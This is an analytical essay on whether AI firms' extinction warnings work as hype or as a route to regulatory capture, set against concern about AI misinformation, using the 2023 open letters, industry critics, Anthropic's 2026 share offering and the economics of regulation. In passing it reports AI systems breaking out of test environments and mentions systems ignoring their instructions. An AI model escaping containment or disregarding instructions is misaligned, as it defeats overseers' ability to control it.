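# Do AI risk warnings serve the companies that issue them? The hype and regulation charge, compared with concern about AI misinformation

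## The two claims and where they came from

In 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a warning that the technology they build could cause human extinction. Critics in the press, universities and rival firms replied that such warnings serve the companies that issue them by making their products sound powerful, encouraging laws that small competitors cannot afford to comply with, and drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. One such harm is the spread of generated text, images and sound that people mistake for truth. The dispute therefore involves two claims about danger, one about extinction and one about misinformation, and a charge about the motives of the people who make the first claim.

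### The vocabulary of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes and criticises a definition of it as an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or curtail its potential. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that researchers who work on bias and discrimination also use "existential" for threats to particular people or communities, so some of the quarrel comes from the two sides using the same word to mean different things.

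The AI in the extinction scenarios is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. An article in The Conversation compares a human trying to understand such a system to an ant trying to understand a human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more modest idea. It means roughly human-level ability across the full range of tasks, though definitions differ. The systems that companies sell are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Some developers keep the weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. People in the dispute often loosely call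 these models "open source".

The other side of the comparison is misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also produce a false statement as if it were fact without anyone intending to deceive, which engineers call a hallucination. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that passes for a recording of a real person or event. Criminals clone the voices of executives and family members to talk victims into transferring money, according to a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

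### Two open letters

The argument took its present shape in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

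Both dangers appear in the letter, which was the first famous document of the 2023 debate. This makes it hard to read the debate as one of extinction against misinformation. The first of the letter's four opening questions is whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and the last is whether to risk losing control of civilization. Its remedies include watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic, as well as audits, liability for harm and public oversight of large computing facilities.

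It would be odd for a frontier developer to want a pause on training, and the executives of the major AI companies did not sign the letter. Elon Musk did, and later reports that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT gave sceptics grounds for suspicion. Bristow and colleagues recount another objection, from researchers who study harms that AI already causes. These researchers thought the letter gave too much room to speculative risks while the industry was doing damage in the present.

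Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared with a different set of signatories. It declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. It proposed no pause and no law. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist. Meta's leaders did not sign. The company signatories and the independent academics are not entirely separate groups, since Hinton, listed as a Toronto professor, had worked at Google until that spring. He said he had left so that he could speak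 freely.

The mixed list of signatories allowed two different headlines. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with "Top AI Scientists", while the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) led with the company heads. Readers who saw only DW's version could reasonably wonder whether the executives had a commercial motive. Few of those readers would have learned that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named misinformation in the press release as one of the immediate risks society was already grappling with.

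The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and speculated about a link between the publicity and AI executives' calls for regulation. The article added that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote the laws. Political scientists call the feared result regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the newspaper, had written in March that for a man in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served a marketing strategy.

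In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the academics Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might carry some risk of extinction but denied that it deserved to be a global priority. They argued that people misusing AI would become dangerous long before any system acting on its own did, and that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to use the technology to gather wealth and power. They also argued that these leaders should shut their data centres at once if they believed that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the leaders thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and his co-authors suspected, then harms already under way should come first.

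### Ng and Gomez

Two people from inside the industry made versions of the charge that same year. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research group, and teaches at Stanford, where Altman was once his student. In an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023, he said that large technology companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists had used the fear as a weapon to argue for damaging legislation. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) summarised this as an accusation of lying, but that word is the reporter's and does not appear in the article's quotations from Ng. The difference matters because managers can stoke a fear for their company's advantage while sharing it, whereas lying means saying what they know to be false.

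In practice, Ng was arguing against licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release a large model. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports his view that the fear of extinction and burdensome licensing are two bad ideas that combine into a "colossally dumb" one, though he favours what he calls thoughtful regulation. In the same report, Musk replied that the danger lay in computing clusters costing billions of dollars, not in a start-up in a garage, which implies that a rule could exempt small developers. Hinton replied that he was a counterexample to what he called a conspiracy theory, since he had left his job at Google to issue the warning.

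Ng was more careful in his own newsletter, The Batch (2023). In his letter of 25 October, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he granted that many worried people are sincere. He had sought some of them out and asked how extinction would come about. They described a terrorist with an AI-designed bioweapon, or a system that wipes out humanity through inattention, as humans have wiped out other species. He found the answers vague and complained that nobody can prove such things won't happen. He then wrote that fear benefits individuals who collect speaking fees, non-profits that raise funds, and legislators who look tough on technology companies. He discussed lobbyists for large companies separately, in a passage on licences and open source.

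Aidan Gomez, a former Google Brain researcher, runs Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. In June, Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* that Gomez had told the *Financial Times* it was "an absurd use of our time" to keep debating a takeover by a superintelligent AGI, which he considered exceptionally improbable. He worried instead about generated content. He said that bot farms could now fill social media with accounts that nobody can tell from human ones, and that people who repeatedly meet the same idea, apparently from all sides, come to believe it "because we're herd animals". He wanted social networks to verify that their users are human. He also warned against letting chatbots give medical advice without a doctor's oversight, because they make things up. Gomez accused nobody of seeking profit in those remarks.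 He said that the extinction debate was a distraction, which it could be even if everyone taking part were honest.

Both men have a stake in the debate. Ng leads AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups. His October letter describes students who were frightened away from AI, and those students were taking courses from one of the fund's portfolio companies. A licensing regime would strongly affect young companies of that kind. Gomez's main proposal would leave most of the work to social networks and little to his company, Cohere, although his point about medical advice does apply to companies like Cohere.

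### Three claims in one charge

The charge that warnings serve the companies combines several causal claims. The hype claim is that warnings of danger raise a firm's sales, funding or valuation by implying that its product is powerful. Ng explained the reasoning in a later letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, saying that investors may conclude that a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". The entry-barrier claim is that firms use warnings to obtain rules that they can afford to follow and smaller or open competitors cannot. The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or legislation away from present harms. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, sales figures cannot show that a law keeps competitors out, and such a law may not reduce the budget for fighting deepfakes.

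Critics often make all three at once. Within a few lines, an essayist in The Nation described the May statement as a way to sell products, shape regulation, protect incumbents (firms already established in a market) and drown out reports of existing harm. The essayist then noted that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI rules, and that he had proposed allowing only firms able to invest in safety to develop AI. The threat suggests that OpenAI wants fewer rules, but the proposal suggests that it wants a particular rule very much. An entry barrier of the kind Ng described consists of rules, so a firm that wants no rules at all gains nothing from it.

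The critics also disagree about how the warnings affect legislation. Ng feared they would lead to too much of it, whereas a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reproduced in part, argued that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulating the industry. Bristow and colleagues list both effects among the ways companies benefit. The two are compatible if a developer welcomes costly licences for very powerful future systems, which few rivals could obtain, and hopes in exchange to escape rules on copyright, privacy or working conditions today. That strategy is coherent, but accusing a company of it is much more specific than voicing general suspicion, and the company's record could refute the accusation, for instance by showing that it also fought the licences. If a critic treats both support for rules and opposition to them as proof of self-interest, nothing a company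 does could count against the charge.

AI companies also don't all benefit from fear in the same way. Writing in The Conversation the day after the May statement, an AGI researcher argued that incumbents stood to gain from licences, which would protect them from free alternatives. He quoted Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, who had called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a defence against competitors. Mostaque had signed the statement, so at least one signatory took the risk seriously but distrusted licences as the remedy. Meta's research chief, Yann LeCun, wanted models to be open and was unconvinced by warnings of doom. A company that plans to give its models away has a commercial reason to play down the danger, while one that sells access to closed models may have a reason to play it up.

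### Why a profitable warning can still be true

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is leaking, and he will earn money if she believes him. He may be honest but mistaken, or he may be trying to cheat her and happen to be right. Whether he profits, whether he believes what he says and whether the roof leaks are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

The roofer's interest does affect how much weight his word deserves. Suppose the homeowner starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a leak. If a careful roofer reports a leak on 90 percent of leaking roofs and 10 percent of sound ones, his report should raise her estimate to about 69 percent (0.18 divided by 0.26). If a roofer reports a leak on every roof, his report should leave her estimate at 20 percent. His greed alone gives her no reason to go lower. For that, she would need reason to think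 he is more likely to report a leak when the roof is sound than when it is leaking.

A motive therefore justifies discounting what someone says, even to nothing, and then looking for evidence that does not depend on him. The homeowner can go up to the attic with a torch or pay a surveyor who does no repairs. For AI, the nearest equivalents are arguments and experiments that outsiders can check, and the judgement of people with no stake in the answer. The dilemma that Lazar and colleagues posed to the signatories bears mainly on what they believe and how urgent they think the danger is. Even if it showed that they were all insincere, the probability of extinction would remain an open question. The article in The Conversation does better because, besides discussing motive, it gives reasons, right or wrong, that concern the danger itself: the models of 2023 learned slowly and from enormous amounts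 of data, and intelligence alone does not confer unlimited power over the physical world.

Ng accepts the principle. In his later letter in The Batch, after listing many incentives for fearmongering, he writes that anyone's actual motives "are hard to guess" and that arguments about substance carry the most weight. The discount for self-interest applies to him when he speaks for open models, and to Gomez when he calls extinction a distraction. It applies much less to Hellman, an electrical engineer, or Robock, a climate scientist, although they may also know less about frontier models than the people who build and sell them.

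## How a warning of danger could sell a product

According to the hype claim, people who hear a company's warning infer that its technology must be powerful, and press coverage spreads that inference widely at no cost to the company. Customers and investors would then raise their estimate of what the product can do, or soon will do, and put more money into it. If any of these steps fails, the warning earns the company nothing.

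Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in October 2026, after a month of alarming headlines about AI, that warnings of its danger can help sell it (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio 2026). He reasoned that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could cause extinction. If AI can do that, he joked, it can "surely handle some work emails". He thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker means it to sell anything.

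### Why fear might work as advertising

The idea predates the present debate. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and then condemns the consequences. For example, a critic who writes that an app controls its users' minds repeats what the app's owner would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists. The hype claim extends his point to executives who act as critics of their own products.

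The New Statesman cited Facebook as a precedent in May 2023. After the 2016 American election, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly apologised for his company's part in the rise of populism, and in the magazine's view each apology strengthened the belief that Facebook could decide elections. That belief appealed to advertisers, who are Facebook's customers, and the company's earnings more than quadrupled. But its earnings were already growing fast before the apologies.

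Clea Bourne, who studies promotional culture at Goldsmiths in London, links doomsday hype to investors' fear of missing out. An investor who suspects that a technology will overturn every industry may worry more about owning no share of it than about paying too much for one.

Experiments with other products also offer some support. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996) that warning labels raised people's interest in watching violent television programmes. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cited studies going back to the 1940s in which people, especially educated or sceptical ones, found an argument more persuasive when the speaker admitted its weaknesses. An executive who talks about danger sounds honest, so his audience may believe the rest of what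 he says about the product.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to AI. A bank that connects a language model to its accounts risks much more than a person who spends an hour watching a forbidden programme. The weaknesses that clever salesmen admit are also usually much smaller than a risk of extinction. A direct test would show the same model to two randomly chosen groups of buyers, give only one group the developer's warnings, and compare what each group offered to pay. Neither Olson nor the New Statesman cites such a test. Both rely on examples, and the New Statesman also uses share prices.

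Some warnings also make a product look worse. A chatbot that invents drug doses is dangerous because it is unreliable. An autonomous system that ignores its instructions may be powerful, but a business that wants its invoices processed will not see this as a selling point. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research similarly said the more immediate issue for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

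Another drawback of general warnings as advertising is that they promote competitors too. If the 2023 extinction statement convinced a reader that AI was immensely powerful, Meta stood to gain along with OpenAI, although Meta's leaders had not signed it. A company that wanted an advantage over its rivals would do better to warn people about its own model.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI issued a warning of that kind in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 and held back the full version as too dangerous to release. The dangers it listed included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The best-known early example of hype through danger was therefore a warning about misinformation rather than extinction.

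OpenAI released the full model that November. According to Olson's column in The Straits Times, the only result was that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. That curiosity fits the hype claim, but it is hard to trace any revenue or investment to it. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away and sold no access to its models until 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, and the publicity may have helped, though an investor of that size could also examine the research for itself.

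In April 2026 Anthropic made a more specific claim, that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in a wide range of operating systems, browsers and other software, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which are bugs still unknown to the software's makers. It decided against a general release and gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. It also announced Project Glasswing, a partnership with technology firms to repair important software before the model became more widely available. Olson noted the "slick video" that accompanied the announcement and Anthropic's planned share offering. She conceded that outsiders who could not examine the model would struggle to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering.

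The Mythos announcement fits the hype claim better than talk of extinction does. It concerned one company's model, and customers would pay for the dangerous skill, since a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. But outsiders can check this skill, because those owners can confirm whether a reported bug was really there. If it was, the announcement advertised a real ability, and "hype" is a strange word for that. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone it left off the list while the restriction lasted.

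### Anthropic's share offering

The warnings of September 2026 came shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described how fears of extinction had reached a mass audience after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. Semafor called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the company's lawyers would word it. Two days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the whole industry to slow down.

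Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders. Its plan to sell shares was therefore at least three months older than the September warnings. Critics could still easily suspect the timing of the warnings, and the warnings could have affected the share price.

Anthropic published the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October with the share price left blank. On 18 November it set the price at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed earlier that month, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an IPO. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others had a right to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,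 but has pared gains since* (2026). Private investors had last valued it at $965 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that trading began on 19 November at $111.50 and the shares ended the day at just over $97.

Anthropic told these buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built and operated it without appropriate safeguards, and it attributed the concern to policymakers, regulators, researchers and some of its own people. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reproduced this central passage. Anthropic also warned that damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

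Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that the risk section took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in a draft, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June. But length alone is weak evidence of salesmanship, because American securities law requires companies to disclose the main risks of buying their shares, and shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger the company had already described to them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a great many risks.

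In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus closely and complained that it played down the danger. He found only a brief, evasively worded mention of existential risk, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as possible. This is some evidence against the hype claim, because people read a prospectus to decide whether to buy shares. If fear raised the share price, Anthropic had good reason to emphasize the danger more.

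Cautious lawyers may account for some of the restraint, but Anthropic still boasted in the same document. It argued that AI could change the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had, and claimed for Claude "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". When the company wanted investors to believe that its product was powerful, it told them so directly. AI firms seem to do the same in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, which offered help with ordinary tasks and used themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

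### What one day's share price can prove

Critics' most concrete evidence comes from the stock market. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that AI could "cause significant harm to the world". OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the New Statesman looked at Microsoft, its main backer. Microsoft's shares rose 1.5 percent from the previous day, adding about $34 billion to its value. The magazine compared this rise with the 4.5 percent gain in Facebook's shares when Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, and concluded that inventing a terrifying threat to humanity was the best thing a company could do for its shareholders.

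Economists test claims like this with an event study. They first estimate the return a share would have earned that day without the event, usually from how it tends to move with the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this estimate. They then compare it with the standard deviation of abnormal returns on ordinary days, which measures how much the share usually moves independently of the market.

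The New Statesman did none of this, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose the market's movement that day implied a rise of 0.1 percent for Microsoft, and suppose its abnormal returns ordinarily have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. Both figures are only illustrations, though of a plausible size for a large technology company. The calculation is then:

- abnormal return = 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 percent
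- abnormal return ÷ standard deviation = 1.4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.93

If abnormal returns follow a bell curve, Microsoft would see a movement at least this large, up or down, on about 35 percent of trading days. Different assumptions would change this result, but not enough to support the argument. If the market had fallen that day and the expected return was a loss of 0.6 percent, the abnormal return would be 2.1 percent, or 1.4 standard deviations, and a movement at least that large happens on about one trading day in six. Researchers usually want nearly two standard deviations before they call a movement surprising, which here means an abnormal return of about 2.9 percent.

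Even a surprising movement in the share price could have had other causes. The day before the hearing, the European Commission had approved Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Investors may also have been relieved that a hearing about regulation went smoothly. Relief is a likely reason for Facebook's gain in 2018, since its shares had dropped sharply in the weeks before Zuckerberg testified. Relieved investors would have been reacting to the prospect of milder rules than they had feared, not to how powerful the technology was.

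The New Statesman used two hearings, one of which was not about AI. A better study would average the abnormal returns over many warnings, so that unrelated price movements largely cancelled out. If those returns had a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, a researcher would need about 18 warnings, chosen before looking at the prices, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true average effect of 1 percent.

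A much larger movement followed on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published a second essay calling for a slowdown and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Even if Anthropic's shares normally move twice as far as the index, they rose about 13 percentage points more than the market's gain would predict.

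Anthropic's shares were volatile at the time, however. They had traded for only six days, too few to estimate their ordinary variation well. They had risen 11 percent on the previous trading day without any essay. They had also fallen 36 percent from their high on 19 November to their low on 25 November, based on prices in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If we assume a standard deviation of 10 percent for daily returns, the abnormal return on 30 November was about 1.3 standard deviations.

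There were also other explanations for the rise in Anthropic's shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cited an analyst's optimistic revenue estimate and the company's addition to a set of share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the stock. It counted the training delay as bad news. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) credited a general recovery in AI shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares were up roughly 7 percent at the opening, after the announcement, so more than half of the day's rise came later.

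Nolan also described a weekend rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. This example fits the hype claim best, because traders who bought on the rumour would have been treating a dangerous capability as a sign of value. But Anthropic had not confirmed the rumour, some experts thought parts of it were exaggerated, and nobody at the company had issued it as a warning.

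### Whether warnings or products brought the money

Anthropic's finances show how hard it is to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of better products. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023. His company took in $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the same months of 2025. Anthropic issued warnings throughout this growth, but it also released more capable models, which could increase both revenue and warnings even if the warnings sold nothing. A model that writes better software attracts customers, and if it can also break into computers, it gives Anthropic a new danger to warn about.

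The way customers pay helps somewhat in deciding between the explanations. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by how much they use its models, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". A frightening headline might persuade a business to try Claude, but it is much less likely to keep that business paying if the model does poor work. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credited the company's rise to its early decision to train models for programming, and the Los Angeles Times credited it to Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

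The third quarter of 2026 offers a crude test of whether alarm sells subscriptions. From July onwards, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their systems had broken out of test environments, and the resignations, essays and predictions of extinction followed in September. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent over the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion. This was slower than in the second quarter, when published totals imply that revenue rose to about 2.4 times its first-quarter level. thezvi attributed the slowdown to what customers thought of the product, citing disappointing models, complaints about how one of them retained customers' data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. However, September's alarm came too late to affect most of the quarter, so the test cannot rule out that it helped sales.

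The hype claim is more plausible for investors than for customers, because investors are paying for profits that may be many years away and nobody can try out a model that does not exist yet. Even so, the clearest change in investors' estimates before the offering came from ordinary financial information. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of learning more about its finances, about six weeks after the September warnings. Fear of missing out may have helped to produce the earlier figure.

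### What warnings cost

A company that frightens the public also harms itself, and the hype claim holds only if the gains exceed that harm. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. Nolan reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Anthropic's own statements can't fairly be blamed for all of this, since people may object to the technology without prompting from its makers. But executives make the objection easier to state when they say they are building something potentially catastrophic.

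Warnings may also make a developer easier to sue. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that has spent years describing the danger in public will have trouble denying that it knew.

A company gives up more by acting on a warning than by issuing one. Amodei wrote on 30 November that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He had described six weeks as substantial in a business where American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Keeping a model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can create an air of exclusivity, but it also gives those customers a reason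 to buy from someone else.

The demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. A warning that persuaded lawmakers to ban it could cost Anthropic far more than the warning was worth as advertising. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei nevertheless asked lawmakers to limit the practice.

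## How safety rules could keep competitors out

A company can profit from a law that costs it money, as long as the law costs its competitors more. The entry-barrier claim relies on this reasoning. Fortune (2026) attributes one version to David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, who says Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models as competitors. His accusation is about Anthropic's intentions, but it also depends on how rules affect firms of different sizes, which economists have studied for more than fifty years.

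### Why a firm might want to be regulated

George Stigler gave the classic account of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep new firms out, suppress substitutes for its products and fix its prices. Firms lobby harder over such favours than voters do, because a few firms each gain a lot while each voter loses too little to look into them. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits tended to be lower where railway hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and higher where farmers owned many trucks. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, which hurt distillers.

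Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules often have idealistic supporters too. His example was a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The two groups never need to meet, and the Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public.

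The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from start-ups and open source as the bootleggers. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, made a milder claim in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, saying that the doomers might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Neither argument shows whether the fears are justified, and an AI executive could sincerely fear the technology and also want protection from competitors.

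A firm can gain from a rule that it must obey itself if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more than its own. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large firm makes 100 units for $8 each and sells them for $10, a profit of $200. A new rule adds $0.50 to its cost per unit but $2 to that of its small competitors, who cut production, and the market price rises to $11. If the large firm still sells 100 units, it now makes $2.50 on each, or $250. The firm gains whenever the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can be profitable even if no competitor goes out of business.

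The example depends on a rule that makes each unit more expensive. A safety audit, by contrast, costs the same whether the model then answers a thousand questions or a billion, so a small developer that has paid for one has no new reason to raise its prices. A fixed cost like this protects incumbents mainly by driving small developers out of the market, deterring them from entering it, or using up money they would have spent on training.

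### A worked example

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The figure is invented, but it would cover twenty specialists at $500,000 each. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every developer and then if it covers only those with revenue of at least $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Law starts at $500 million |
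|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If the law covers everyone, the smallest firm pays 20 percent of its revenue, a thousand times the largest firm's share, which could easily turn its profit into a loss. The threshold exempts the smallest firm, so the heaviest burden falls on firms just above the line, which pay about 2 percent.

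Crossing the threshold also becomes expensive. A firm that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs makes about $100 million just below the threshold, but needs revenue of $550 million to make as much above it. Some firms would rather stay small. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found this in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and unusually many firms have 49. The smallest firms do not always suffer most, despite the common assumption. In the United States, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated that compliance takes its largest share of the wage bill at workplaces with about 500 employees, and a smaller share at both smaller and larger ones.

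### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

American laws on frontier AI set their thresholds in computing power, money or both. They measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the computing threshold but replaced the cost threshold with one based on revenue. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations have lighter duties. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computing and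 revenue thresholds.

A rough calculation shows who can reach such a line. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and rents for $2 an hour. These are plausible figures for Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Then:

- 10²⁵ operations take 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million
- 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million
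- 10²⁷ operations take 690 million chip-hours and cost about $1.4 billion

A $10 million compliance bill would add about 7 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run at the 10²⁶ threshold, which the developer could afford. For a run at the 10²⁵ threshold, the same bill would add about 70 percent. The choice between the two thresholds therefore matters a great deal to small developers.

### Whom each kind of rule burdens

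A licence before training would probably be harder on newcomers than the other designs under discussion, because they would have to wait for it. If a start-up rents computers for $20 million a month and the regulator takes three months to decide, the start-up spends $60 million before it can train anything, while an incumbent can keep selling last year's model. Sacks made a similar complaint in August about a proposed body that would test and approve models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and pointed out that aviation and drug regulators can take years to approve a product.

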